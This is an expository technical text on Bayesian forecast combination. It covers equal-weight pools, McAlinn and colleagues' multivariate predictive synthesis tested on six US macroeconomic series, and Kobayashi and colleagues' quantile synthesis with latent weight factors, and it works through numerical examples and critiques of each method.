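The equal-weight pool was 64 points ahead of the average model, so it gave the actual outcomes about 42% more density in a typical quarter. Because the pool averages three densities, its density is never less than a third of the best model's. Its log score in any one quarter can therefore trail the best model's by at most $\log 3$, or 1.1 points, whereas a single model's can trail by any amount. The models differed most in the quarters that all of them predicted badly, and over the fifty worst quarters the factor model did almost as well as the pool.

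Re-estimating the weights each quarter did nearly 7 points worse than equal weights, although there were only three weights to estimate and the best constant ones were close to a third each. It beat equal weights only from 1985 to 2007, when the VAR was clearly the best model and took 94% of the weight on average. Model averaging ended with all its weight on the factor model and did about as well as that model alone. The exercise used data as they stood in February 2012, so forecasters at the time would have had slightly different numbers. The version that Amisano and Geweke published in 2017 also recommends the equally weighted pool.

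### What a single weight costs

A joint pool does badly when the forecasters are good at forecasting different series. Take two forecasters and two series, with all errors independent. Forecaster A has error variances of 1 on the first series and 4 on the second, and forecaster B has 4 and 1. If both report their uncertainty correctly, each has an expected joint log score of −3.53. Each also has an expected sum of squared errors of 5, so joint criteria like these cannot separate them, however long the record.

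With a common weight $w$ on forecaster A, the combined errors have a total variance of

$$\bigl[w^2+4(1-w)^2\bigr]+\bigl[4w^2+(1-w)^2\bigr]=5\bigl[w^2+(1-w)^2\bigr],$$

which is smallest at $w=0.5$, where it equals 2.5. Separate weights put 0.8 on the better forecaster for each series, and the total falls to 1.6. That is 36% less, and the single-weight pool forgoes all of it.

How much a single weight loses depends on whether the same models do well on every series. In the Australian study they did, so the loss was probably small. With six US series, discussed below, the VAR that best predicted unemployment a month ahead was the worst at predicting the interest rate. Separate weights are noisier, though, so pooling them across series can still help.

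### A regression for each series

McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, kept a separate weight for every series and still obtained a joint distribution. (The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the paper in 2020.) They extended the dynamic regression of Bayesian predictive synthesis from one outcome to a vector. Each series $i$ has its own intercept $\theta_{i0t}$ and its own weights $\theta_{ijt}$ on the latent forecast values $x_{ijt}$. Stacking the $N$ regressions gives

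$$y_t=F_t\theta_t+\nu_t,\qquad \nu_t\sim N(0,V_t),$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\omega_t,\qquad \omega_t\sim N(0,W_t).$$

The vector $\theta_t$ contains an intercept and $J$ weights for each of the $N$ series in turn, so it has $N(J+1)$ entries. Each row of $F_t$ contains a 1 and the $J$ latent values for one series, with zeros elsewhere, so forecasts of unemployment do not enter the equation for inflation. The residual covariance matrix $V_t$ is full, with a variance for every series and a covariance for every pair. Both $\theta_t$ and $V_t$ change over time, and two discount factors control how fast they change.

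The latent values for one forecaster, $x_{jt}=(x_{1jt},\dots,x_{Njt})$, are a single draw from the forecaster's joint density, so they keep that density's dependence between series. Draws from different forecasters are independent, as in the single-series model.

With $J$ forecasters and known weights, the covariance from the earlier two-series calculation becomes

$$\operatorname{cov}(y_{1t},y_{2t})=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{1jt}\,\theta_{2jt}\,c_{jt}+v_{12,t},$$

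where $c_{jt}$ is the covariance in forecaster $j$'s density and $v_{12,t}$ is the residual covariance. A joint pool passes on each forecaster's covariance as it is, but here the weights multiply it, and they can reverse its sign. If a forecaster's density has a covariance of 0.5 between inflation and wages, and the forecaster's weights are 0.6 for inflation and −0.3 for wages, its contribution is $0.6\times(-0.3)\times0.5=-0.09$. The residual covariance then has to make up the difference, and because the model estimates it from past outcomes, it can.

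This model also lacks the property in McConway's theorem. The combined forecast of inflation plus wages depends on the two latent values separately, so the forecasters' densities for the sum are not enough to compute it.

Nothing in the equations makes the weights for different series resemble each other. A forecaster's weight for inflation and its weight for wages are independent before any data arrive, and each then follows its own path. If the residuals were uncorrelated and every forecaster supplied independent densities for the series, the model would split into $N$ single-series syntheses. Latent-factor weights, by contrast, tie the paths together directly.

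Estimation repeats three steps thousands of times. The computer draws a whole history of weights given the latent values and covariance matrices, then a history of covariance matrices, and then new latent values consistent with both the forecasters' densities and the outcomes. In the last step, high inflation makes it more likely that a forecaster's latent value for inflation was high. If that forecaster's density links inflation to wages, the latent value for wages also changes, and so does the estimate of the wage weight. McAlinn and colleagues rerun the whole simulation every month as new data arrive.

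### When correlated residuals sharpen the weights

The model is a dynamic version of the seemingly unrelated regressions that Arnold Zellner introduced in 1962. Each of Zellner's regressions has its own outcome, predictors and coefficients, and they are related only because their errors are correlated. Estimating them together can still be more precise than estimating them one at a time.

An error in the combined inflation forecast comes partly from the weights and partly from noise. If the residuals for inflation and wages usually move together, this month's wage residual can be used to estimate part of the noise in inflation. Subtracting that part leaves a less noisy outcome from which to estimate the inflation weights. The gain is limited because the wage weights are also uncertain, which makes the wage residual uncertain.

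The limit is easy to calculate for two series with one forecaster, an intercept in each equation and weights that stay constant. Let $r$ be the correlation between the residuals, which for simplicity the analyst knows, and let $q$ be the correlation over time between the forecasts of the two series. Then

$$\frac{\text{variance of the weight, estimated jointly}}{\text{variance of the weight, estimated separately}}=\frac{1-r^2}{1-r^2q^2}.$$

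| Variance ratio | $q=0$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.9$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $r=0.5$ | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |
| $r=0.8$ | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1 |

Joint estimation adds nothing when the residuals are uncorrelated or when the forecasts for the two series move in exact proportion. With several forecasters, it also adds nothing if every equation has the same predictors, for example if the equation for each series includes every forecaster's forecast of every series.

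Unfortunately, the two correlations tend to rise together. Growth in Norway and Sweden probably has correlated residuals because the two economies share shocks, but those shocks also make forecasts of their growth similar. With $r=0.8$ and $q=0.9$, joint estimation cuts the variance of a weight by only a quarter. It could help more with inflation and unemployment, whose forecasts differ more, but their residuals may also be less correlated. The analyst has to estimate $r$ too, and a poor estimate reduces the gain.

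Correlated residuals also change how the weights respond to a single surprise. In this example, two series have one forecaster and no intercept. Each series has a latent value of 2, a residual variance of 0.2 and a weight with variance 0.01. The table gives the change in each weight after the outcome exceeds the prediction by 0.8, either in both series or only in the first.

| | Miss in both: weight 1 | Miss in both: weight 2 | Miss in series 1 only: weight 1 | Miss in series 1 only: weight 2 |
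|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated residuals | +0.067 | +0.067 | +0.067 | 0 |
| Residual correlation 0.8 | +0.040 | +0.040 | +0.120 | −0.080 |

When both series miss by the same amount, the correlated model attributes most of the miss to a shared shock and changes the weights less. A shared shock is an unlikely explanation when only the first series misses, so the first weight changes more. The second weight falls even though the second series was predicted perfectly, because a shared shock would have raised that outcome too, and the lack of a miss suggests that the weight was slightly too high.

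If a forecaster misses in Norway, Sweden and Canada at the same time, a model with correlated residuals and unconnected weights treats the misses as bad luck that hit all three countries together. A model that borrows strength across the series would instead change all three weights faster. The weights should stay where they are if the cause is a one-off event such as a strike, but they should move if the forecaster's method has stopped working. Because the model of McAlinn and colleagues gives the weights no common structure, it can represent a forecaster getting worse at everything only as separate declines that happen to coincide.

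### Six US series

McAlinn and colleagues tested the model on six monthly US series: inflation, wages, unemployment, consumption, investment (measured by an index of new manufacturing orders) and the short-term interest rate. The five forecasters were VARs with time-varying coefficients that differed only in their lags, which were 1 month, 1 to 3 months, 1 to 12 months, 1, 3, 6 and 9 months, and 1, 6 and 12 months. Each series had an intercept and a weight for each forecaster, making 36 coefficients in total. The data began in 1986, estimation of the synthesis weights began in July 1993, and the test covered the 180 months from 2001 to 2015. They fitted a separate synthesis model for each forecast horizon of 1, 12 and 24 months.

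All the weights started at 0.2. Both discount factors were 0.99, so an outcome from five years earlier counted 55% as much as the latest one. The benchmarks were the five VARs, Bayesian model averaging, and an optimal pool whose weights maximised the past joint log score. Both benchmark combinations therefore gave each forecaster one weight for the whole vector.

| Mean squared error, one month ahead | Best single VAR | Model averaging | Optimal pool | Synthesis |
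|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.0135 | 0.0146 | 0.0137 | 0.0130 |
| Wages | 0.1105 | 0.1111 | 0.1170 | 0.1063 |
| Unemployment | 0.0206 | 0.0218 | 0.0212 | 0.0207 |
| Consumption | 0.3889 | 0.3971 | 0.3776 | 0.3775 |
| Investment | 13.22 | 13.21 | 12.87 | 12.83 |
| Interest rate | 0.0204 | 0.0215 | 0.0214 | 0.0203 |

The best single VAR differs from row to row, and nobody could have picked it in advance. On every series, synthesis either came within 1% of it or beat it by at most 4%. Synthesis also beat model averaging on all six series, by 3% to 11%. It nearly tied with the optimal pool on consumption and investment, but its error on wages was 9% lower. Separate weights should bring this kind of gain, because the pool's weights reflected overall performance and two of the five VARs were poor at wages, with errors about 36% higher than those of synthesis.

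The differences are much larger at longer horizons. The errors at 12 and 24 months are for the total change over the period, except for the interest rate.

| Mean squared error | Best VAR, 12 months | Optimal pool, 12 months | Synthesis, 12 months | Best VAR, 24 months | Optimal pool, 24 months | Synthesis, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.427 | 0.479 | 0.219 | 2.74 | 2.73 | 0.92 |
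| Wages | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.553 | 2.41 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Unemployment | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Consumption | 7.25 | 6.92 | 5.88 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| Investment | 6,378 | 6,759 | 4,269 | 38,151 | 41,648 | 5,927 |
| Interest rate | 4.66 | 5.35 | 3.31 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 5.5 |

Two years ahead, synthesis cut the error by two thirds for inflation, by three quarters for the interest rate and by more than 80% for investment. Wages are the exception, because the one-month VAR predicted them better at both long horizons, by 20% at 12 months and 8% at 24.

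The joint log scores follow the same pattern. The next table gives each rival's total over the 180 months minus the total for synthesis.

| Log score relative to synthesis | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single VAR | −45.8 | −119.1 | −445.8 |
| Worst single VAR | −118.6 | −535.1 | −808.3 |
| Model averaging | −47.3 | – | – |
| Optimal pool | −43.5 | −338.5 | −339.9 |

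One month ahead, synthesis gave the actual vector of outcomes about 27% more density than the optimal pool did in a typical month. At 24 months, it gave more than six times the pool's density. At both long horizons, model averaging put all its weight on the one-month VAR, so its results are essentially those of the best single VAR in this table.

The one-month lead is less certain than it looks in the table. In the version that McAlinn and colleagues circulated in August 2018, the squared errors are the same, but the synthesis model's log-score lead over every VAR and over model averaging is 14.8 points smaller. The synthesis model's own log score therefore seems to have changed between drafts, by about a third of its margin over the closest VAR. McAlinn and colleagues also tried a range of priors and discount factors and chose values that forecast well, although they report that nearby values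 lead to the same conclusions.

The large gains at long horizons probably come more from correcting bias than from modelling dependence. The VARs forecast poorly two years ahead, and McAlinn and colleagues gave the intercepts more freedom at that horizon, with a prior variance of 0.1 instead of the 0.001 they used one month ahead. They report that the weights moved little and the intercepts adapted more. A pool has no intercept, so it cannot make this correction.

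The study also has no comparison with six single-series syntheses, which would show how much the joint draws and the correlated residuals contribute. A flexible regression with separate weights beat several methods that use one weight for the whole vector, but this result does not show whether linking the series improved the weights.

McAlinn and colleagues also used the joint distribution to forecast inflation and unemployment under a fixed interest rate. Starting from October 2008, they held the rate at 0.1% for two years, close to what the Federal Reserve did, and forecast both series for October 2010. All five VARs predicted falling prices. The synthesis forecast was closer to actual inflation than any of theirs and much less uncertain. For unemployment, one VAR had a slightly better central forecast than synthesis but a far wider range. Forecasts of this type need a model of the dependence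 between the interest rate and the other series, which separate single-series models do not provide. The exercise covers only one date, so it illustrates the method but does not test it.

### Erratic weights

The August 2018 draft calls the estimated weights for one-month-ahead forecasts "somewhat erratic". The weights were most erratic in the calm years before the financial crisis, when the five VARs made nearly the same forecasts. McAlinn and colleagues attribute this to the collinearity of the forecasts and to a tight prior that kept the intercepts close to zero, leaving the weights to absorb any bias. After the crisis the forecasts diverged and the weights became more stable. The weights for 12 and 24 months ahead were steadier throughout.

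When two forecasts of a series are nearly identical, past data give a much more precise estimate of their total weight than of how to divide it. If the forecasts have equal variance and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated difference between the two weights is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times the variance of their sum. At $\rho=0.98$ the ratio is 99, so the standard error of the difference is about ten times that of the sum. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the past data about as well as 1.2 and −0.2.

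While the forecasters agree, any division of the total weight among them gives nearly the same combined forecast. When they disagree, weights that were harmless in calm times can produce very different forecasts. Synthesis coped well with this in the test. For inflation one month ahead, it only matched the best VARs before the crisis, but it beat them during and after it.

Collinearity also makes the weights hard to interpret. For inflation, the weights on the VARs with one and three months of lags were highest until the crisis and then dropped quickly, while the weights on the two VARs that skip months rose. McAlinn and colleagues read this as a structural change in the economy, from short-lived to longer-lasting dynamics. That may be right, but some of the movement could be weight shifting among forecasts that are hard to tell apart with the available data. For wages, the VAR with twelve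 months of lags had a negative weight throughout, which partly offset the positive weights on the models with shorter lags.

Five similar VARs and six series make a small application for this type of model. McAlinn and colleagues expect difficulties with many more series, because the model estimates a covariance matrix that changes over time. That matrix has 21 distinct entries with six series and would have 171 with eighteen countries. They suggest using sparse graphical models or latent factors, or grouping the series or the forecasters. Simplifying the covariance matrix would still leave the weights for different series unconnected, with each estimated mainly from the record of its own series.

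## Weights built from common latent factors

Kobayashi and colleagues leave the errors of different series independent and link the weights instead, reversing the choice McAlinn and colleagues made. All the series share a few weight factors, which are unobserved quantities that drift over time, and fixed loadings turn those factors into each series' own weights. Kobayashi and colleagues also forecast one quantile at a time, whereas McAlinn and colleagues forecast a mean, so they need a different synthesis function.

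### Synthesis for one quantile

A regression that minimises squared error estimates the mean of the outcome. In 1978 Koenker and Bassett proposed minimising the quantile loss at level $\tau$ instead, which estimates the $\tau$ quantile. Bayesian estimation needs a probability density for the errors, and in 2001 Yu and Moyeed pointed out that the asymmetric Laplace density matches the quantile loss:

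$$p(e)=\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{\rho_\tau(e)}{\sigma}\right).$$

The logarithm of the density is a constant minus the loss divided by the scale $\sigma$, so the coefficients that maximize the likelihood also minimize the total loss. The density consists of two exponential curves that meet at zero. The area under the left-hand curve is $\tau$ for any value of $\sigma$, so an error with this density is negative with probability $\tau$.

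For a single series, Kobayashi and colleagues put this error into the dynamic regression of Bayesian predictive synthesis:

$$y_t=\theta_{0t}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{jt}x_{jt}+e_t,\qquad e_t\sim AL(\tau,\sigma_t).$$

The intercept and weights follow random walks, as before. Since $e_t$ is negative with probability $\tau$, the outcome falls below the weighted sum (including the intercept) with probability $\tau$. This sum is therefore the $\tau$ quantile of the outcome, given the intercept, the weights and the latent forecast values. For example, if $\tau=0.1$, the intercept is −0.2, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the latent values are −0.5% and −1.5%, then the model's 0.1 quantile for growth is −1.0%.

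The latent value $x_{jt}$ is now a draw from forecaster $j$'s distribution for its own $\tau$ quantile. The distribution reflects the uncertainty that remains when a statistical model estimates a quantile from limited data. If observed predictors such as interest rates replaced these draws, the equations would be the dynamic quantile linear model that Gonçalves, Migon and Bastos (2017) introduced in *Dynamic quantile linear models*. An earlier method, from *Bayesian Dynamic Quantile Model Averaging* (2016), combines quantile forecasts over time by averaging several quantile regressions whose coefficients change.

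Normal errors make the weights move in proportion to the size of the miss, but with asymmetric Laplace errors the slope of the log density is constant on each side of zero, so the size of the miss makes no difference once the outcome is well away from the predicted quantile. A 30-point fall in growth, for example, moves the estimated quantile no further than a 5-point fall. Suppose that uncertainty about the weights gives the predicted 0.1 quantile a variance of 0.25, and that $\sigma=0.5$. An outcome far above the quantile raises the estimate by $0.25\times0.1/0.5=0.05$ points, and an outcome far below lowers it by $0.25\times0.9/0.5=0.45$ points. These adjustments cancel when one outcome in ten falls below the estimate, as should happen for a 0.1 quantile.

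Estimation relies on a way of writing the asymmetric Laplace error that Kozumi and Kobayashi worked out in 2011:

$$e_t=\kappa_1s_t+\sqrt{\kappa_2\sigma_ts_t}\;z_t,\qquad \kappa_1=\frac{1-2\tau}{\tau(1-\tau)},\quad \kappa_2=\frac{2}{\tau(1-\tau)}.$$

Here $z_t$ is a standard normal draw and $s_t$ is an exponential draw with mean $\sigma_t$. Given $s_t$, the error is normal with a known mean and variance, so the standard updating formulas for dynamic linear models apply. At the median, $\kappa_1=0$ and the error is centred on zero. At the 0.1 level, $\kappa_1$ is positive (8.9) because most outcomes lie above the 0.1 quantile. An extreme outcome makes a large $s_t$ likely, which raises the variance for that quarter and limits the outcome's influence.

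### The error density is only a working assumption

Kobayashi and colleagues use asymmetric Laplace densities for growth rates, although growth rates do not follow that distribution. The density's upper tail is nine times as long as its lower tail at the 0.1 level, and the proportions are reversed at the 0.9 level, so the two densities cannot both describe the same growth rates. Using both still works because the location of each density is a good estimate of the quantile even when the rest of its shape is wrong.

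The evidence for this comes from finance, where analysts estimate the return that a portfolio falls below on one day in twenty. Giri and Zheng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall under the Asymmetric Laplace Working Likelihood in Bayesian Quantile Regression*, fitted the asymmetric Laplace density to 2,512 daily returns on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The estimated 0.05 quantile was −1.735%, close to the historical −1.744%. But the same fit put the average return on days at or below the quantile at −1.89%, while the historical average was −2.81%. The density has a single scale, which fixes the ratio between its rates of decay below and above the quantile, and the fund's returns do not have that ratio. In simulations, 95% intervals for the tail average contained the true value 95.9% of the time when the data were asymmetric Laplace and never when they followed a normal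 or a Student-t distribution.

A synthesis at the 0.05 level therefore estimates the 0.05 quantile but gives very little information about how far outcomes fall below it. The flaw also affects the uncertainty about the weights. The scale $\sigma_t$ determines how far each outcome moves the weights and also affects the width of their posterior distribution. *On posterior concentration rates for Bayesian quantile regression* (2018) describes corrections to the posterior variance that make intervals for fixed coefficients valid in large samples. Kobayashi and colleagues apply no such correction, so their intervals for the weights are best treated as approximate.

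De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products*, use a more flexible error distribution to forecast the daily flow of the San Lorenzo River in California from river-flow products issued by a European and a US weather agency. Their extended asymmetric Laplace density has an extra parameter that changes the skewness without moving the chosen quantile. They also combine the sources without regression weights, treating each agency's product as a measurement of the same unobserved quantile of the flow, plus its own discrepancy that changes over time.

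Fitting each level separately also means that the forecast for the 0.10 quantile can come out above the forecast for the 0.15 quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Kobayashi and colleagues sort the nineteen forecasts into ascending order and then build a distribution by simulation, following a method by Mitchell and colleagues. They spread 500 of 10,000 draws evenly between the 0.05 and 0.10 quantiles, another 500 between the 0.10 and 0.15 quantiles, and so on. Normal curves fitted to the two outermost quantiles on each side supply the tails. *exdqlm* (De Leon, 2026) describes an R package that also combines separately fitted quantiles into one distribution after estimation. Neither procedure connects the weights at neighbouring levels, and the weight factors connect only countries at a given level, so a forecaster can have a weight of 0.9 at the 0.10 level and −0.2 at the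 0.15 level.

### From weights to factors

With $N$ series, the regression gains a subscript for the series:

$$y_{it}=\theta_{i0t}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{ijt}x_{ijt}+e_{it},\qquad e_{it}\sim AL(\tau,\sigma_{it}).$$

Kobayashi and colleagues replace the random walk for each $\theta_{ijt}$ with a sum of products:

$$\theta_{ijt}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lambda_{ij\ell}\,u_{j\ell t}=\lambda_{ij}'u_{jt},$$

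$$u_t=u_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad w_t\sim N(0,W_t).$$

All countries share the weight factors $u_{j\ell t}$, which change every quarter. The loadings $\lambda_{ij\ell}$ differ by country and forecaster and are constant over time. There are $L$ factors for each forecaster and $L$ for the intercept, and the vector $u_t$ contains all $L(J+1)$. A single discount factor controls how fast they all change. In the growth application $L$ is 5, and a shrinkage prior, described in the next section, pulls the loadings on unnecessary factors towards zero.

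Suppose a forecaster's model becomes less accurate after a change in how oil prices affect growth. One of that forecaster's weight factors could have large positive loadings for oil importers, small loadings for countries that trade little oil and negative loadings for exporters. If that factor fell, the forecaster's weight would drop in Japan and Korea, rise in Norway and stay about the same in countries that trade little oil. This is an illustration, since Kobayashi and colleagues do not give their factors an economic meaning.

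Shared weights and separate weights are both special cases of the equation. If a forecaster has one factor and every country has the same loading on it, every country has the same weight on the forecaster. If there are as many factors as countries and each country loads only on its own factor, the weights are separate. Between these cases, a small $L$ allows countries to have different weights, but the differences follow a few common patterns.

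Unlike the weight factors, the intercept factors are not multiplied by a forecast, so when one falls, the predicted quantile falls directly in every country with a positive loading on it. Other models of quantiles for several series use common factors in this way, and one such model is among the four forecasters in the growth application. Kobayashi and colleagues' new step is to put factors on the weights as well.

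The idea of putting factors on changing coefficients comes from earlier research on vector autoregressions (VARs). In 2005 Cogley and Sargent let every coefficient of a VAR drift separately. *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* (2020) credits them with observing that a few factors can reproduce nearly all the drift, and lists three later papers that built such factors into the model. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, offer a reason. If the economy is non-linear, the coefficients of a linear model will appear to change over time. A few economic shocks cause all of those changes, so the coefficients should move together. In US quarterly data from 1954 to 2013, they found that a few factors accounted for most of the movement in a five-variable VAR with 70 changing parameters. Their factor model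 also forecast better than one in which every parameter followed its own random walk.

The theory concerns the coefficients of a model of the economy, which are only indirectly related to weights on forecasters. It would carry over to those weights if the forecasters' methods fail for common reasons, as they probably do when all the forecasters are statistical models that use similar data. It would not cover a forecaster who does worse in one country after losing a good analyst there.

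Factors can also be shared across forecasters instead of countries. *Combining Large Numbers of Density Predictions with Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (Chernis, 2023) uses such factors to combine many forecasts of one series.

### How a surprise in one series moves another series' weight

A small example has two series, one forecaster, no intercept and one weight factor $u$. Before the new data arrive, $u$ has mean 1 and variance 0.25. The loadings are 0.8 for series 1 and 0.4 for series 2, so the weights have prior means 0.8 and 0.4. The latent forecast values are 2 and 1, and the errors are normal with variance 1, as they would be for a median forecast given a draw of $s_t$. The model predicts $0.8\times2=1.6$ for series 1 and $0.4\times1=0.4$ for series 2.

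Suppose that only series 1 has been published, and that it comes in at 2.6, a miss of 1. In terms of the factor, the equation for series 1 is $y_1=1.6\,u+e_1$. The prediction has variance $1.6^2\times0.25+1=1.64$, and the update to the factor is

$$u:\;1+\frac{0.25\times1.6}{1.64}\times1=1.244 .$$

The weights become $0.8\times1.244=0.995$ and $0.4\times1.244=0.498$. Although series 2 has not been published, its weight rises by about a quarter and its predicted value rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The variance of the factor falls from 0.25 to 0.152, so the weight for series 2 is also more precise.

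With separate weights that start with the same means and variances as in the factor model, series 1's weight would also rise to 0.995, but series 2's would stay at 0.4. The factor therefore doesn't change how a series' weight is updated when that series' outcome is the only one available.

When series 2 is also published, the factor estimate combines the evidence from both series. The table gives the resulting weights when series 1 is again 1 point above its prediction.

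| Outcome for series 2 | Weight 1, factor model | Weight 2, factor model | Weight 1, separate | Weight 2, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet published | 0.995 | 0.498 | 0.995 | 0.400 |
| As predicted | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0.400 |
| 1 point above | 1.038 | 0.519 | 0.995 | 0.438 |
| 1 point below | 0.943 | 0.471 | 0.995 | 0.362 |

In the last row, the outcome for series 2 is below its prediction, but its weight still rises from 0.400 to 0.471. Series 1 has more influence on the factor because its loading and forecast are both twice as large, so its outcome is a stronger signal and outweighs the evidence from series 2. This is sensible if the loadings are right, but if series 2 in fact has little to do with series 1, the model has moved series 2's weight in the wrong direction.

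The influence of each series on the factor depends on the product of its loading and its forecast, so a country whose forecast is near zero has almost no influence that quarter. This probably happens fairly often, because forecasts of low growth quantiles are often close to zero. The sign of the forecast also matters. If both series miss by −1 but the forecast for series 2 is −1 instead of 1, series 1 pushes the factor down and series 2 pushes it up, because more weight on a negative forecast lowers the prediction. The factor falls to 0.82, compared with 0.70 if the forecast for series 2 were 1. In a worldwide slump, different countries can therefore push a forecaster's factor in opposite directions.

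Asymmetric Laplace errors cap each country's influence on a factor, so one country can't move it much, however deep its collapse. These influences add up, though, and eighteen countries that all fall below their 0.1 quantiles in the same quarter can move the factor a long way.

### The covariance between two series' weights

Let $P_{jm,t}$ be the covariance between forecaster $j$'s factors and forecaster $m$'s factors in quarter $t$. For given loadings, the covariance between country $i$'s weight on forecaster $j$ and country $k$'s weight on forecaster $m$ is

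$$\operatorname{cov}(\theta_{ijt},\theta_{kmt})=\lambda_{ij}'\,P_{jm,t}\,\lambda_{km}.$$

In the example, the covariance between the two weights is $0.8\times0.25\times0.4=0.08$. Their variances are 0.16 and 0.04, so their correlation is exactly 1. The covariance determines how much a surprise in series 1 moves the weight for series 2. The second weight moves $0.08/0.16=0.5$ times as much as the first, so when the first rises from 0.8 to 0.995, the second rises from 0.4 to 0.498.

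With only one factor, the two weights always keep a ratio of 2 to 1 and change sign at the same time, which is very restrictive. A second factor weakens this dependence. Suppose it is independent of the first and has the same variance, and the loadings are (0.8, 0) for series 1 and (0.4, 0.3) for series 2. The covariance between the weights is still 0.08, but series 2's weight now has a variance of 0.0625, and the correlation falls to 0.8. A surprise in series 1 moves series 2's weight by the same amount as before but leaves more uncertainty about that weight.

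The stacked vector of all the weights has a $90\times90$ covariance matrix $\Lambda P_t\Lambda'$, where $\Lambda$ contains the loadings. The 450 fixed loadings and the 325 distinct entries of $P_t$ determine all 4,095 distinct entries of this matrix. The discount factor controls how $P_t$ changes.

The prior of Kobayashi and colleagues gives every loading a mean of zero, independently across countries. Before any data arrive, the loadings for Norway and Sweden are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the expected covariance between their weights is zero. The model therefore has to learn from the outcomes that similar countries should have similar weights. An analyst who knows that the Norwegian and Swedish economies are closely related has no direct way to include that knowledge in the model.

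The data identify only the product of loadings and factors. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 with a factor at 1 give the same weights as loadings of −1.6 and −0.8 with a factor at −0.5. With five factors, there are 25 redundant loadings for each forecaster and 25 for the intercept, 125 of the 450 in all. This is harmless for forecasting, but a plot of one loading or one factor has no definite interpretation. Researchers who want to interpret the factors have to impose restrictions to fix them, and *General Bayesian time-varying parameter VARs for predicting government bond yields* (2021) points to the standard ones from the factor-model literature.

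### Counting what moves

The growth application replaces the 90 changing coefficients with $5\times(4+1)=25$ changing factors and $18\times5\times5=450$ fixed loadings. The table compares this setup with two that leave the weights unconnected, for one quantile level and the first sample, which has 60 quarters and 1,080 growth rates.

| | Eighteen separate models | One joint model without factors | Factor model |
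|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients that change each quarter | 90 | 90 | 25 |
| Fixed loadings | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Total unknown coefficients, 60 quarters | 5,400 | 5,400 | 1,950 |
| Distinct covariance entries to update each quarter | 270 | 4,095 | 325 |

The factor model has fewer unknowns once the sample exceeds about seven quarters, because each further quarter adds 25 coefficients instead of 90. It still has nearly two unknown coefficients for every observed growth rate, so the estimates depend heavily on the random walk and the prior on the loadings.

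### Without factors, the joint model splits into eighteen

Kobayashi and colleagues add factors because a joint model with 90 changing coefficients requires many operations on large matrices and would make too little use of information across countries. Their equations imply a stronger version of both points, derived below, though they do not make this argument themselves.

If the errors are independent across countries, as specified, and so are the starting distributions of the coefficients and the draws of the latent forecast values, the joint covariance matrix of the 90 coefficients starts with zeros between any two countries. Discounting divides the whole matrix by a number, which leaves the zeros in place. Norway's growth depends only on Norway's own five coefficients, so observing it updates only their distribution. The zeros therefore remain after the update, and the same steps apply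 in the next quarter. The covariance matrix of the random-walk steps could in principle link coefficients of different countries, but the discount factor builds it from the coefficients' current covariance matrix, which has no such links.

Each country's coefficients therefore evolve exactly as they would in a model of that country alone. The joint model uses no information across countries, so there is no reason to run it as a joint model. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (2019) relies on the same property in models that split a set of series into single-series models for updating and rejoin them for forecasting. Independent priors across series lead to independent posteriors, and the computation needed for updating grows in proportion to the number of series.

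Whether the factors save computation therefore depends on what they are compared with. The main matrix operations on an $n\times n$ matrix take time roughly proportional to $n^3$, which is 729,000 for a joint update of 90 coefficients and 15,625 for 25 factors. Eighteen updates of five coefficients each total only 2,250, and separate computers could run them at the same time. The factor model is thus roughly 47 times faster than the joint model and seven times slower than the eighteen small ones, before counting the extra work of estimating the loadings. Using factors instead of the small updates is therefore justified only if they give better weights.

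### Independent errors

The model leaves out correlation between the errors, and this has two consequences, both of which again follow from the equations.

The model links the predicted outcomes for different countries only through uncertainty about the weights and intercepts. In the two-series example, the outcomes have a covariance of $1.6\times0.4\times0.25=0.16$ and a correlation of 0.12 before the first observation. After series 1 is published and the factor is better known, the correlation between the predictions for a similar quarter drops to 0.08, and it would be zero if the weights were known perfectly. This is unrealistic, because real economies remain related even when analysts learn more about their forecasters. The model therefore cannot give a sensible probability that growth falls below −1% in both Norway and Sweden in the same quarter. Kobayashi and colleagues report only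 mild and sporadic correlations between countries' predicted quantiles.

The factors also move too far after a common shock, because the model treats the countries' errors as independent. Suppose that the loading times the forecast is 1 for each of eighteen countries, the factor has variance 0.25, and every error has variance 1. All eighteen countries then miss by 1 point in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the factor should move by $18/22=0.82$. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the eighteen misses contain only as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and the factor should move by 0.32. The model of McAlinn and colleagues allows for correlated errors but has no common factor for the weights. A model with both would have to divide a common miss between them, and a single quarter of data is not enough to determine the split.

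In practice the error may be smaller than in this example, because the cap on each country's push limits it and low discount factors let the model recover within a few quarters. But the intercept factors also respond to common misses, so a single bad quarter can lower every country's predicted quantiles for some time afterwards.

### Weights centred on zero

Kobayashi and colleagues seem to have had equal weights in mind as a starting point, since they start every weight factor for their four forecasters at an average of 1/4. But each weight is a sum of loadings times factors, and the loadings have mean zero and are independent of the starting factors. The expected starting weight is therefore

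$$E(\theta_{ij0})=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}E(\lambda_{ij\ell})\,E(u_{j\ell0})=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}0\times\tfrac14=0 .$$

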